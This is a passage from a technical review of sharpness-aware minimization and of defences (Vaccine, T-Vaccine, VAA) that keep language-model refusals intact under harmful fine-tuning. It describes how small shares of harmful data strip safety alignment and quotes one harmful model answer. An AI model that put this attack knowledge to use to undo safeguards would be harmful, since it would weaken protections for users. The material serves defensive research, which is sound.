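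### The algorithm and its purpose

SAM aims to minimize the worst-case loss within distance ρ of the weights, plus the usual penalty on large weights. It follows the same steps as AWP but doesn't attack the images. On each batch, it computes the gradient g at the current weights w, computes a second gradient at w + ρg/‖g‖, and returns to w to take an ordinary training step with the second gradient. SAM uses ρ to limit the change to the whole weight vector, while AWP limits the change to each layer separately. Each SAM step needs two gradient computations instead of one. To keep the comparison fair, Foret and colleagues also trained the networks without SAM for twice as many epochs and used the better score.

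SAM still outperformed ordinary training in nearly every test. It cut the error of a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 from 2.2% to 1.6%, and that of a ResNet-152 on ImageNet from 20.3% to 18.4%. The gains were much larger when some training labels were wrong. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels randomly flipped, a small ResNet reached 68.8% accuracy on clean test images with ordinary training and 93.4% with SAM.

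The generalization bound that motivated SAM can't explain these gains. Its proof notes that the bound holds trivially, because its right-hand side exceeds 1, whenever

$$\|w\|^2>\rho^2\left(e^{4n/k}-1\right)$$

for n training examples and k weights. With 50,000 images and 11 million weights, this covers every network whose weight vector is longer than about 0.14ρ. Foret and colleagues recommend ρ = 0.05 as a default, which puts the threshold at 0.007, far below the length of any realistic network's weights.

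### The gradient norm and the Hessian

Since the predicted rise in loss at the perturbed weights is ρ‖g‖, SAM approximately minimizes L(w) + ρ‖g‖, the loss plus ρ times the length of its gradient. Doing this by gradient descent requires the gradient of ‖g‖, which depends on how the slope changes from place to place. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, holds this information. Differentiating ‖g‖² = g·g gives 2‖g‖∇‖g‖ = 2Hg, so

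$$\nabla\big(L+\rho\|g\|\big)=g+\rho\,\frac{Hg}{\|g\|}$$

For 11 million weights, H would have about 10¹⁴ entries. SAM never has to compute them, because the gradient at the perturbed weights already contains the product it needs:

$$\nabla L(w+\delta^*)\approx g+H\delta^*=g+\rho\,\frac{Hg}{\|g\|}$$

In the earlier example, g = (3, 4) and ρ = 0.1. If the loss curves only along the first weight, with a second derivative of 20, then Hg/‖g‖ = (12, 0) and the SAM gradient is (4.2, 4). Because the loss gets steeper along the first weight, SAM changes that weight more, whereas ordinary training would change the second more.

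As a further approximation, Foret and colleagues drop a term from the derivative of L(w + δ*) that arises because δ* depends on w. This term is proportional to ρ²/‖g‖, so it is small while the gradient is large and can grow as training converges. Consistent with this, updates with and without the term pointed in almost the same direction for the first half of training and then gradually diverged. Surprisingly, the network trained without the term had the lower test error, which Foret and colleagues could not explain.

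### How close SAM gets to the worst point

Foret and colleagues compared SAM's single gradient step with several steps of projected gradient ascent. The single step did about as well for most of training, but found much less sharpness near the end. On CIFAR-10, the estimated sharpness at the end of training, measured on the error rate, was 0.17 with one step and 2.26 with five. Yet the test error was 2.77% in both cases, so SAM's effect on generalization doesn't seem to depend on finding the true maximum.

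Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, question the usual explanation of SAM for a related reason. SAM computes a gradient at one point and applies it at another, but a gradient from an arbitrary distant point would be useless. They propose that SAM's second gradient works because, when applied at the original weights, it points more directly towards the worst region than the first gradient does. For a loss that curves upward in every direction, they prove that this holds beyond some minimum distance, unless the two gradients are parallel. They also prove that the plane of the two gradients contains a better direction than SAM's.

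The two-weight example shows both effects. At distance 1 from the starting point, the loss rises by 8.6 along the ordinary gradient, by 10.2 along the SAM gradient, and by 13.3 along the worst direction, which is about (0.98, 0.17). SAM's direction is an improvement, but it closes only about a third of the difference between the ordinary gradient and the worst direction.

More ascent steps don't reliably help, because the path can curve, and the last gradient may then point the wrong way when applied at the starting point. In Chen and Zhou's experiments with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, SAM's accuracy was 80.93% with one step and 80.65% with four. Their alternative, XSAM, tests 20 to 40 directions in a plane once per epoch and moves away from the one with the highest loss. XSAM raised accuracy to 81.27% with one step and 81.37% with four, and barely increased training time. On ImageNet, the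 gain was 0.18 points.

These small gains suggest that SAM is already good enough for its original purpose. The directions SAM misses are a bigger concern in later uses such as unlearning, where the defender expects other people to change the weights and an attacker can look for those directions.

### SAM against altered images

Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether training on weight perturbations alone protects against input perturbations. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 for 100 epochs by ordinary training, SAM or adversarial training, ran each experiment three times, and attacked the results with 10 steps of PGD. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were:

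| Training method | Clean images | Attack of 1/255 per pixel | Attack of 2/255 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.6% | 39.6% | 8.9% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.6% | 45.1% | 9.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 56.1% | 15.6% |
| Adversarial, total change up to 16/255 | 94.5% | 82.2% | 61.7% |
| Adversarial, 1/255 per pixel | 93.7% | 86.4% | 75.5% |
| Adversarial, 2/255 per pixel | 92.8% | 87.4% | 79.6% |
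| Adversarial, 8/255 per pixel | 84.2% | 81.5% | 78.4% |

The fourth row limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to the image, not the change to each pixel.

SAM clearly helps against attacks of size 1/255, and a larger ρ helps more. But most of the protection is gone at 2/255, and the usual test on CIFAR-10 uses 8/255. Wei and colleagues did not report results for SAM at that size, but the trend suggests that very little protection would remain.

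They recommend SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when a developer can't accept lower clean accuracy or much more computation. Their own CIFAR-10 results weaken the argument about accuracy. Adversarial training with the smallest budget lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 points relative to ordinary training, and the network resisted the 2/255 attack four times as often as the best SAM network. The argument is stronger on CIFAR-100, where the same adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 76.9% to 74.8% and SAM raised it to 78.7%. Even there, accuracy under the 2/255 attack was 31.4% for adversarial training and 6.5% for SAM. SAM does save computation, since it adds only as much as ordinary training uses, while adversarial training with 10 PGD steps adds about ten times that amount.

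*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024), by the same group, extended the work using AutoAttack. It limited the total change to each image to a Euclidean length of 32/255, or about 0.125. This is a small attack, because shifting all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image by just 1/255 gives a length of 0.217.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
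|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 93.9% | 13.9% | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SGD | 94.5% | 31.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 51.8% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 per pixel | 84.5% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 52.4% |
| Adversarial, total change up to 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 64.2% | 57.5% |

SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the ordinary batch-by-batch method, and Adam is a popular variant that adapts the step size for each weight. The paper's headline result is the rise from 3.4% to 25.4% on CIFAR-100, which uses Adam as the baseline. SAM normally runs on top of SGD, so 11.4% is the fairer starting point, and the gain is then 14 points instead of 22. That is still a substantial effect, and it's reassuring that it survives AutoAttack. (For SAM at ρ = 0.3 on CIFAR-10, the paper gives both 47.8% and 57.8%. The lower figure fits the neighboring results better.)

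SAM's benefit varied a lot between networks. In a comparison of architectures on CIFAR-10, it added 11.9 points under AutoAttack for the PreAct ResNet-18 but only 2.4 for a WideResNet and 2.9 for DeiT, a vision transformer. SAM also didn't improve every kind of robustness. On images with ordinary corruptions such as fog and snow, it scored 32.6%, below SGD's 34.9%.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews, and attacked it by substituting words in the reviews. SAM reduced the success rate of one attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and of another from 84.1% to 74.5%, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered reviews.

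### A model with one strong feature and many weak ones

Both papers explain the effect with a simplified classifier. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p, and n weak features follow normal distributions with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. An attacker who can shift every feature by ε, with ε below η, can't change the sign of the strong feature but can make all the weak ones less informative. The classifier predicts the sign of

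$$w_1x_1+x_2+\dots+x_{n+1}$$

A larger w₁ makes it rely more on the strong feature. The values that maximize accuracy under ordinary and adversarial training are

$$w_1^{*}=\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2\eta},\qquad w_1^{AT}=\frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}{2(\eta-\varepsilon)}$$

With p = 0.9 and η = 0.1, ordinary training gives a weight of 11.0. Adversarial training with ε = 0.05 doubles it to 22.0.

For SAM, the papers perturb w₁ by up to ε and maximize the worst resulting accuracy. Accuracy falls more slowly above the ordinary optimum than below it, so SAM's best weight is slightly higher. This supports the claim that SAM, like adversarial training, favors the strong feature.

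The published size of the effect is wrong, though. The papers estimate SAM's weight as w₁*(1 + ⅔ε²), but their proof replaces a factor e^(−w²/2n) with e^(−w²). Keeping the n gives

$$w_1^{SAM}\approx w_1^{*}\left(1+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3n}\right)$$

With 100 weak features, even a weight budget of 5, nearly half of w₁, raises the best weight only from 11.0 to 11.9. So the corrected model predicts almost no benefit from SAM at ordinary budgets and can't explain the gains in the experiments.

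The model is also very restricted. The classifier is linear, the loss is the error rate instead of cross-entropy, and SAM may perturb only one weight while the others stay fixed at 1. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis doesn't apply directly to networks with many layers.

### The exact match in one linear layer

A more direct connection between the two kinds of perturbation comes from a single linear layer, which multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. Changing the input by δ adds Wδ to the output, and changing the weights by Δ adds Δx. The two changes have the same effect on the output if Δx = Wδ. One solution is

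$$\Delta=\frac{W\delta x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2},\qquad\text{since}\qquad \Delta x=W\delta\,\frac{x^{\top}x}{\|x\|^2}=W\delta$$

It follows that W(x + δ) = (W + Δ)x. This Δ is the smallest weight change that satisfies the equation, with a norm of ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖. Relative to the layer's norm, it is never larger than δ is relative to the input's norm.

Take this example:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad x=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix},\quad \delta=\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

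The original output is (2, 3), and the altered input gives (3, 3.5), a difference of Wδ = (1, 0.5). Since ‖x‖² = 5, the matching weight change is

$$\Delta=\frac15\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.4\\0.1&0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

Leaving the input alone and using W + Δ also gives (3, 3.5).

So for one example and one layer, a network that tolerates every weight change of up to 1% of the layer's norm also tolerates every input change of up to 1% of the input's norm. If a typical pixel value is about 0.5, shifting every pixel by 1/255 changes the image by about 0.8% of its norm, and a shift of 8/255 changes it by about 6%. This rough calculation may partly explain why SAM helps mainly against the smallest attacks.

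### One weight change for many inputs

The match breaks down when the same Δ has to serve other inputs. Its effect on a second input x′ is

$$\Delta x'=W\delta\;\frac{x\cdot x'}{\|x\|^2}$$

In the example, Δ has 80% of its original effect on the input (2, 1), no effect on (2, −1), and the opposite effect on (−1, −2). An attacker who alters images can choose a different change for each image.

To reproduce N separate input changes δᵢ, a single weight change Δ must satisfy Δxᵢ = Wδᵢ for every i. Such a Δ exists if the inputs xᵢ are linearly independent, although it may have to be very large when some of them are nearly parallel. But the number of linearly independent inputs can't exceed the number of entries in each input. CIFAR has 50,000 training images with 3,072 entries each, so in a fully connected layer applied directly to the images, generally no single Δ can match all the attacks. Convolutional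 layers have the same problem even with one image, because they apply the same small filters to about a thousand overlapping patches.

SAM therefore trains against a much more limited set of changes than adversarial training does. Zhang and colleagues obscure this difference by writing the SAM objective with the maximum inside the average over examples, as if each image had its own weight perturbation, but the standard algorithm finds one perturbation per batch.

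Foret and colleagues studied an intermediate case, in which they divided each batch into groups of m examples and computed a separate perturbation for each group. This also suits training on several processors. Smaller groups tended to give better accuracy on new images, and sharpness measured on smaller groups better predicted the generalization gap. At m = 1, every example would have its own weight change, as in the exact match above. They measured accuracy only on unaltered inputs, so it is unclear whether smaller groups also make networks more robust to altered ones.

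### Translating between inputs and parameters in deep networks

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, extend the match from one layer to a whole network. They approximate the network's output as linear in small changes to the input and to the parameters. With Jₓ and J_θ as the matrices of derivatives with respect to each, the two changes have the same effect when

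$$J_\theta\Delta=J_x\delta$$

If both matrices have full rank, every small input change has a matching parameter change and vice versa. For input changes of length up to γ, a ball of parameter changes with the following radius contains all the matches:

$$\max_x\ \frac{\sigma_{\max}(J_x)}{\sigma_{\min}(J_\theta)}\;\gamma$$

Here σ_max and σ_min are a matrix's largest and smallest singular values, the largest and smallest factors by which it can stretch a vector. For a single linear layer, the ratio is the largest singular value of W divided by ‖x‖, which agrees with the bound above.

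Their theorem covers far more networks than the strong-and-weak-features model, but it allows a different Δ for each input. Yoo and Yoon conclude from the theorem that a low loss around the parameters guarantees a low loss around the inputs. That would follow if the loss on every example stayed low, but SAM controls only the average. Suppose a weight change raises the loss on one image by 10 and leaves the other 49,999 unaffected. The average rises by only 0.0002, so the loss landscape looks flat even though a matching change to that image would fool the network.

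The theorem is more useful in the other direction. If a network's loss is low at every point near every training image, it also stays low under the matching parameter changes. Yoo and Yoon use this to argue that data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered images, leads to flatter minima when some of the altered images stay close to the originals.

Their experiments partly support this. On CIFAR-10, three augmentation methods that produce nearby images all gave flatter networks than ordinary training on three measures of flatness. But flatness in the weights evidently doesn't determine robustness to altered inputs, because the flatter networks did little better against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. PixMix, which mixes training images with other pictures, cut one sharpness measure from 1.01 to 0.37, but its error under such an attack rose slightly, from 98.5% to 99.5%.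 Under an attack that limits the total change, its error fell from 77.7% to 65.2%.

### The rescaling objection

In 2017, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*, which is that rescaling a network can make it much sharper without changing what it computes. For example, suppose a network with two positive weights outputs w₂·ReLU(w₁x) and is trained to output 1 for the input 1, with the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give zero loss and produce the same output for every input. The largest curvature at these minima is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. Within a radius of ρ = 0.05, the worst-case rise in loss is about 0.0026 for the first pair and 0.125 for the second.

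The two networks respond identically to every input, so they are equally robust to altered inputs. Sharpness with a fixed ρ therefore can't by itself cause that robustness. This objection makes comparisons of sharpness between different architectures or training methods hard to interpret. It doesn't show that SAM fails, since training runs that start from similar weights and use the same settings may never produce such lopsided networks.

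The usual reply is to measure perturbations relative to the weights. Adaptive SAM (ASAM), a 2021 variant, limits the change to each weight in proportion to that weight's size. In the two-weight example, relative changes a and b turn the product w₁w₂ into w₁w₂(1 + a)(1 + b), which is the same for both networks. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that ASAM at ρ = 0.5 had better clean accuracy than SAM (95.7% against 94.5%) but worse accuracy under AutoAttack (44.2% against 58.4%). This shows that correcting for scale doesn't automatically improve robustness, but not that ASAM is inherently less robust, because the two methods' budgets have different units.

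Scale-invariant measures have a mixed record as predictors, too. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues tested them on image classifiers trained from scratch and on fine-tuned CLIP and BERT models. Overall, sharpness did not correlate well with generalization. It correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, and in several cases the sharper networks did better on data unlike their training data. Stutz and colleagues did find a strong correlation between average-case flatness and robustness, but they studied networks trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images, so their result is little help in predicting the effect of SAM when training on clean images.

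*Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) multiplies the curvature of the loss by the scale of the weights and uses the result to bound how much the loss can change when a network's internal features change. Later researchers used an approximation of this measure for the last layer to certify robustness, which means guaranteeing that no input change below a given size would raise the loss by more than a set amount.

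*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that this certificate can fail badly. One problem is that adding the same vector to the last layer's weights for every class can make the approximate measure grow without limit, even though it shifts all the scores equally and so leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Subtracting the average weight vector across the classes fixes this.

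The other problem is that a minimum of the training loss only requires the average gradient to be zero, while the certificate assumes that each example's gradient is zero and so only the curvature matters. Opazo gives a dataset of three identical inputs, x = 1, two with label 1 and one with label 0. The training loss is lowest when the classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3. The gradients of the three examples then cancel, but none is zero. Changing the input to 0.99 raises the loss on a label-1 example by 0.00232, more than 210 times the certificate's limit of 0.000011.

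Opazo found the same problem in five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. In all 10,240 combinations of network and image, changing the last layer's input features by up to 0.3% of their norm raised the loss by more than the curvature term allowed. At 0.1%, the slope term that the certificate leaves out was typically 10.6 times the curvature term. An attack on an input exploits this slope, which can be steep for an individual image even where the average loss is flat. Opazo's corrected bound includes the slope term and held in all of these tests.

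## Vaccine: training refusals to survive shifts in hidden embeddings

Opazo disturbed the features entering the last layer of an image classifier. *Vaccine*, by Tiansheng Huang, Sihao Hu and Ling Liu, applies the same kind of disturbance at every layer of a language model. During the alignment stage, the model learns to keep giving safe answers while the vectors passing between its layers shift in the direction that most disrupts those answers. Later fine-tuning also shifts these vectors, and the method aims to keep the answers safe when that happens. In the first tests, Vaccine resisted small amounts of harmful data, but the model it protected was already giving harmful answers to more than 40% of harmful prompts.

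### Harmful embedding drift

A language model turns each word or piece of a word into a vector, which its layers transform one after another. The vectors these layers produce are called hidden embeddings. Huang, Hu and Liu ran the alignment data through a model before and after user fine-tuning, recorded the output of each attention layer (the part that combines information from different words), and measured the length of the difference between the two outputs. The difference grew with the share of harmful examples in the user's data, so they called it harmful embedding drift.

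Some drift is unavoidable. If fine-tuning adds Δ to a layer's weights W, the output for the same input x changes by Δx, just as in the single linear layer of the previous section. In a deep model, the earlier layers have changed too, so the input arrives with a shift d of its own:

$$(W+\Delta)(x+d)-Wx=\Delta x+Wd+\Delta d$$

Harmless fine-tuning therefore causes drift as well.

Huang, Hu and Liu conjectured that drift breaks the alignment, but their evidence was circumstantial. Drift and the harmful score rose together as they added harmful data. In one run, drift began to climb around step 1,000 and the alignment loss around step 1,500. We would expect that order if drift caused the loss to rise, but we would also expect it if both came from the weights moving to fit the harmful examples, since a model that is nearly certain of its safe answers can tolerate some drift before its probabilities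 change much.

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly in *Safety Anchor* by training a model on harmful examples while strictly limiting the drift. The model still lost its refusals. Between steps 120 and 480, the drift stayed near 35 while the harmful score rose from 12% to 59%. Fine-tuning on a benign task caused more drift than this. Limiting how far the weights could move didn't work either. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance they had moved went from 0.90 to 0.88, while the harmful score rose from 8% to 73%.

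The size of the drift therefore doesn't determine whether refusals survive, but its direction might, because embeddings can change position while staying the same distance from where they started. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracks the direction in a model's internal vectors that is associated with refusing. During ordinary instruction fine-tuning, this direction rotated in all three language models studied, most of all early in training. The paper's suggestion that this rotation contributes to the loss of safety is only a guess. *RefusalGuard* (2026) considers a similar mechanism, in which harmful prompts stop activating the region linked to refusal. It also considers a second, in which the prompts stay inside that region but so close to the edge that a small disturbance pushes them out.

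These results are less damaging to Vaccine than they may seem, because Vaccine trains the model to tolerate a shift in any direction, up to a certain length, rather than limiting drift during fine-tuning. The practical difficulty is making that length large enough.

### The objective and the two passes

Let e_l be the output of layer l and ε_l a shift added to it. Vaccine solves

$$\min_w\ \max_{\|(\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_L)\|\le\rho}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L(w,\epsilon;\,x_i,y_i),\qquad e_l=f_{w_l}(e_{l-1})+\epsilon_l$$

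Each x is a harmful prompt and each y a safe answer to it. The layers share one budget ρ, because the limit applies to the length of all the shifts joined into a single vector. A first-order approximation like SAM's gives the worst shifts:

$$\epsilon_l^*=\rho\,\frac{\nabla_{e_l}L}{\sqrt{\sum_k\|\nabla_{e_k}L\|^2}}$$

Suppose a model has two layers, with gradients of length 3 and 4, and ρ is 2. The combined gradient has length 5, so the shifts have lengths 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 and 2 × 4/5 = 1.6. Their combined length is 2, the maximum allowed. The second layer gets the larger shift because the loss is more sensitive to changes there.

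Each training step takes two passes through the model:

1. Run a batch forward and backward, and collect the gradient of the loss with respect to every layer's output.
2. Scale these gradients to get the shifts ε_l.
3. Run the same batch again, adding each shift to its layer's output, and compute the gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Update the weights with that second gradient.

Vaccine applies SAM's perturbation to the embeddings instead of the weights. It is easy to use because it needs no harmful answers. Without them, however, it trains against the shifts that are worst for the safe answers, which may not resemble the shifts that harmful fine-tuning produces.

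### Results on Llama2-7B

Huang, Hu and Liu aligned Llama2-7B for 50 epochs on 2,000 harmful prompts with safe answers from BeaverTails. To simulate a customer's fine-tuning, they then trained it for 20 epochs on 1,000 examples, mostly film reviews to label as positive or negative. Both stages used rank-8 LoRA. The learning rate for fine-tuning was 0.00001, the same low rate as in the survey's experiments and a hundredth of the rate for alignment. They measured the harmful score on 500 unseen prompts.

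| Harmful share of user data | Harmful score, SFT | Harmful score, Vaccine | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6% | 42.4% | 94.2% | 92.6% |
| 1% | 49.8% | 42.2% | 94.4% | 92.6% |
| 5% | 52.6% | 42.8% | 94.8% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 48.2% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 56.6% | 94.2% | 95.0% |

Vaccine's advantage peaks at 9.8 points with 5% harmful data and shrinks to 3.4 points with 20%. With 500 prompts, 3.4 points is about one standard error. Huang, Hu and Liu argue that a provider's ordinary screening would probably catch a dataset that is one-fifth harmful. That is reasonable for a fine-tuning service, but it doesn't help with open weights, which people can fine-tune without a provider screening their data.

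Larger datasets also weakened the defense. With the harmful share fixed at 5%, Vaccine's score rose from 41.4% with 500 examples to 55.4% with 2,500, while SFT's rose from 49.6% to 61.4%. On GSM8K (school math problems), where training used more data and 50 epochs, Vaccine scored 65.0% and SFT 68.4%.

### The score before fine-tuning

In an experiment on combining Vaccine with another method, the Vaccine-aligned model had a harmful score of 43.8% before any user fine-tuning, meaning it already failed on more than two in five harmful prompts. After fine-tuning with 5% harmful data it scored 42.8%, so the attack had no measurable effect. This supports the claim that Vaccine resists a small amount of harmful data, but the alignment it preserved was weak to begin with.

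Much of Vaccine's advantage over SFT also doesn't depend on harmful data. Vaccine was already 6.2 points ahead when the user's dataset contained none, compared with 9.8 points ahead at 5%. Going from 0% to 20% harmful data raised the score by 11.4 points for SFT and 14.2 for Vaccine, so Vaccine was less resistant by that measure.

A model can also have a low harmful score without being safe. Llama2-7B with no alignment scored 34.2% after fine-tuning on clean film reviews, well below the aligned models. Huang, Hu and Liu explain that it had learned to answer in single words. When asked where to buy a slave, it replied "market", which the moderation model classed as harmless. The alignment data had taught the aligned models to write full answers, and some of those were harmful.

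Liu, Lin and colleagues, who developed a successor to Vaccine, later used an enriched version of the alignment data. In their tests, SFT and Vaccine both scored about 1% after clean fine-tuning, so differences under attack mostly reflect resistance. Vaccine did better than in the original experiments, scoring 45.7% with 20% harmful data against 71.9% for SFT. This is the best evidence that embedding perturbation does something useful. It also shows that a good starting point doesn't make a model resistant, since SFT's 71.9% is worse than the 60.0% it scored in the original paper. (The training schedules differed, so the comparison between papers is rough.)

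### The budget, random noise and the cost

A larger ρ lowers the harmful score and eventually costs accuracy. These are the results with 10% harmful data:

| ρ | Harmful score | Accuracy | Alignment loss, start of fine-tuning | Alignment loss, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.4% | 94.4% | 0.0040 | 0.0437 |
| 0.1 | 56.8% | 95.0% | 0.0041 | 0.0300 |
| 1 | 54.4% | 94.4% | 0.0047 | 0.0075 |
| 2 | 49.0% | 93.6% | 0.0051 | 0.0065 |
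| 5 | 46.2% | 92.8% | 0.0059 | 0.0071 |
| 10 | 44.2% | 89.0% | 0.0077 | 0.0089 |

The last column casts doubt on the idea that models become harmful by forgetting their alignment data. Raising ρ from 0.01 to 1 cut the final alignment loss by 83% but did not change the harmful score. Even the highest loss in the table, 0.0437, corresponds to a typical probability of about 96% for each next word of the safe answers, so none of these models had forgotten much of that data. They failed on harmful prompts they had not seen, and the loss on the training prompts did little to predict those failures.

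The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) lists sensitivity to perturbation strength as a weakness of Vaccine, since a bad setting can make the defense fail or destabilize training.

Random noise did much worse than gradient-based shifts, as in the image experiments. Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.005 gave a harmful score of 56.0% and an accuracy of 73.8%, while Vaccine with ρ = 2 gave 49.0% and 93.6%. Noise with a variance of 1 brought the harmful score down to 16.6%, the lowest in the comparison, but it made the model useless, with accuracy falling to 46.6% on a task with two possible labels.

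The second pass doubles the time per step, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds on an A100 processor, and adds 0.12 GB to the about 38 GB of memory already used. A provider incurs this overhead only once, during alignment. Huang, Hu and Liu also tried a version that perturbs the embeddings only on every 100th step, which reduces the overhead. It took 2% longer than SFT and scored 51.0%, against 50.4% for full Vaccine and 59.2% for SFT in the same comparison.

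They then perturbed the embeddings much less often. Alignment takes 20,000 steps (2,000 examples in batches of 5, for 50 epochs), so perturbing every 10,000th step means only two perturbed steps. That version still scored 53.2%, keeping two-thirds of the full benefit. It's hard to see how two steps could do this. Either the code keeps applying old perturbations in a way that the published algorithm doesn't show, or scores vary by several points between training runs. If scores vary that much, Vaccine's lead of 7 to 10 points is less secure than it looks.

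### Tests on newer and harsher setups

Lu and colleagues tested Vaccine on Llama3.1-8B with 10% harmful data. After fine-tuning on film reviews, the model answered 61.4% of harmful prompts harmfully, compared with 67.8% for SFT. Over four tasks, the averages were 62.5% and 70.7%, and accuracy on the user's task was almost 5 points lower with Vaccine. The reduction in harmful answers is about as large as in the original paper, but a model that still answers 62% of harmful prompts harmfully is not usefully protected.

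Lu and colleagues' own method works during fine-tuning, so only a provider can enforce it. It keeps the final hidden embedding of a few harmful prompts close to its original value, and it cut the score on film reviews to 5.8%. The same constraint left the score at 76.8% when applied at layer 2 of 32, and at 55.9% even at layer 30. They think this is because the layers after the constraint can rebuild the harmful answer, which may be part of why stable embeddings in the middle of a model don't guarantee refusals.

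Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, fine-tuned aligned models on 500 examples, all harmful. Their Vaccine model refused 100% of test prompts before the attack and 30% after it. Vaccine combined with Booster, a defense based on weight perturbations, refused only 20% after the attack, though a moderation service rated its answers less harmful on average (0.315 against 0.411 for Vaccine alone).

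However, the test used only ten prompts, and when Akram and colleagues repeated the run for the combined method, the model refused 40% of them. They call their results indicative at best. Their version of Vaccine also gives every layer the full budget, while the original shares it across layers. With ρ = 2 and 32 layers, the combined shift has a length of 2√32, or about 11.3, while the original limits it to 2.

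### T-Vaccine: perturbing selected layers

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Vaccine*, tested whether every layer needs perturbing by applying Vaccine to only the first layers of Llama2-7B and varying how many. Perturbing about 20 layers gave a harmful score of 14.6%, compared with 23.8% for all 32. They also found that the loss on harmful answers had a much smaller gradient in the last ten layers than in the earlier ones, and concluded that the last ten matter less for safety.

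Their method, T-Vaccine, uses this gradient to choose layers. It runs harmful prompts and harmful answers through the model, measures the length s_l of the gradient at each layer's output, and turns the lengths into probabilities:

$$s_l=\|\nabla_{e_l}L_{\text{harm}}\|,\qquad p_l=\frac{s_l}{\sum_k s_k}$$

In a model with three layers and gradient lengths of 6, 3 and 1, the probabilities would be 60%, 30% and 10%. T-Vaccine recalculates the probabilities every 200 steps. At each step it uses them to draw 8 of the 32 layers at random, freezes the others, and runs Vaccine's two passes on those eight. Unlike Vaccine, it needs some harmful answers, but 200 were enough.

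Freezing layers saves memory because the processor doesn't have to store their activations and gradients for the update. Peak memory use fell from 34.25 GB to 23.45 GB, a 32% reduction. This is just low enough to align a 7B model on a 24 GB consumer graphics card.

T-Vaccine also had a lower harmful score than SFT and Vaccine at every share of harmful data:

| Harmful share of user data | SFT | Vaccine | T-Vaccine |
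|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 14.4% | 9.2% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 30.9% | 23.8% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 71.9% | 45.7% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 79.2% | 59.9% | 48.3% |

T-Vaccine's accuracy on the film reviews averaged 92.0%, slightly above Vaccine's 91.6% and below SFT's 94.4%. It did especially well at limiting harmful answers when the user's task was sorting news articles (a harmful score of 9.6% against 27.5% for Vaccine) or solving math problems (18.0% against 34.3%). On Qwen2-7B the attack barely worked even against SFT, whose harmful score was 2.6%, so results on that model don't distinguish the methods.

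The reason for T-Vaccine's gain is less certain than the scores. T-Vaccine perturbs fewer layers but also trains fewer at each step, so some of the gain may come from freezing the rest. Liu and colleagues did not test SFT with the same layers frozen. Varying the number of layers from 8 to 17 made little difference, with the score staying between 14.2% and 15.8%.

The scores are also noisy. As ρ rose from 3 to 6, the harmful score went from 15.0% to 19.8%, then 10.6%, then 16.6%. A sensible trade-off wouldn't make the score rise, fall and rise again, so scores probably vary by several points between runs. T-Vaccine's lead of 8.8 points at a 10% share is no larger than the drop between two neighboring values of ρ, so its lead across all the shares and tasks is stronger evidence.

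### Vulnerability-Aware Alignment: refusals that are easily forgotten

Vaccine and T-Vaccine treat all alignment examples alike. In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) found that harmful fine-tuning undoes some safe answers much more easily than others. When they fine-tuned an aligned model on film reviews with 10% or 20% harmful data, it lost its safe answers on roughly twice as many alignment examples as with clean data, and many of the same examples were affected each time. The pattern also held across film reviews, news articles and math problems. Perturbing the weights raised the loss more steeply on these vulnerable examples than on the others, so their loss landscape is sharper.

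Their method, VAA, starts by finding these examples. As a stand-in for a future user's data, Chen and colleagues fine-tune an already aligned model on the Alpaca instruction dataset with 10% harmful data. At T points during this run, they put every alignment prompt to the model again and count how often its answer has become harmful:

$$\text{ForgotNum}_i=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{1}\big(\text{HS}_i^t>\text{HS}_i^0\big)$$

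HS is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one. Examples with a count above zero form the vulnerable group, and the rest form the other.

A fresh alignment run then trains on both groups with a weight perturbation. For group i the objective is

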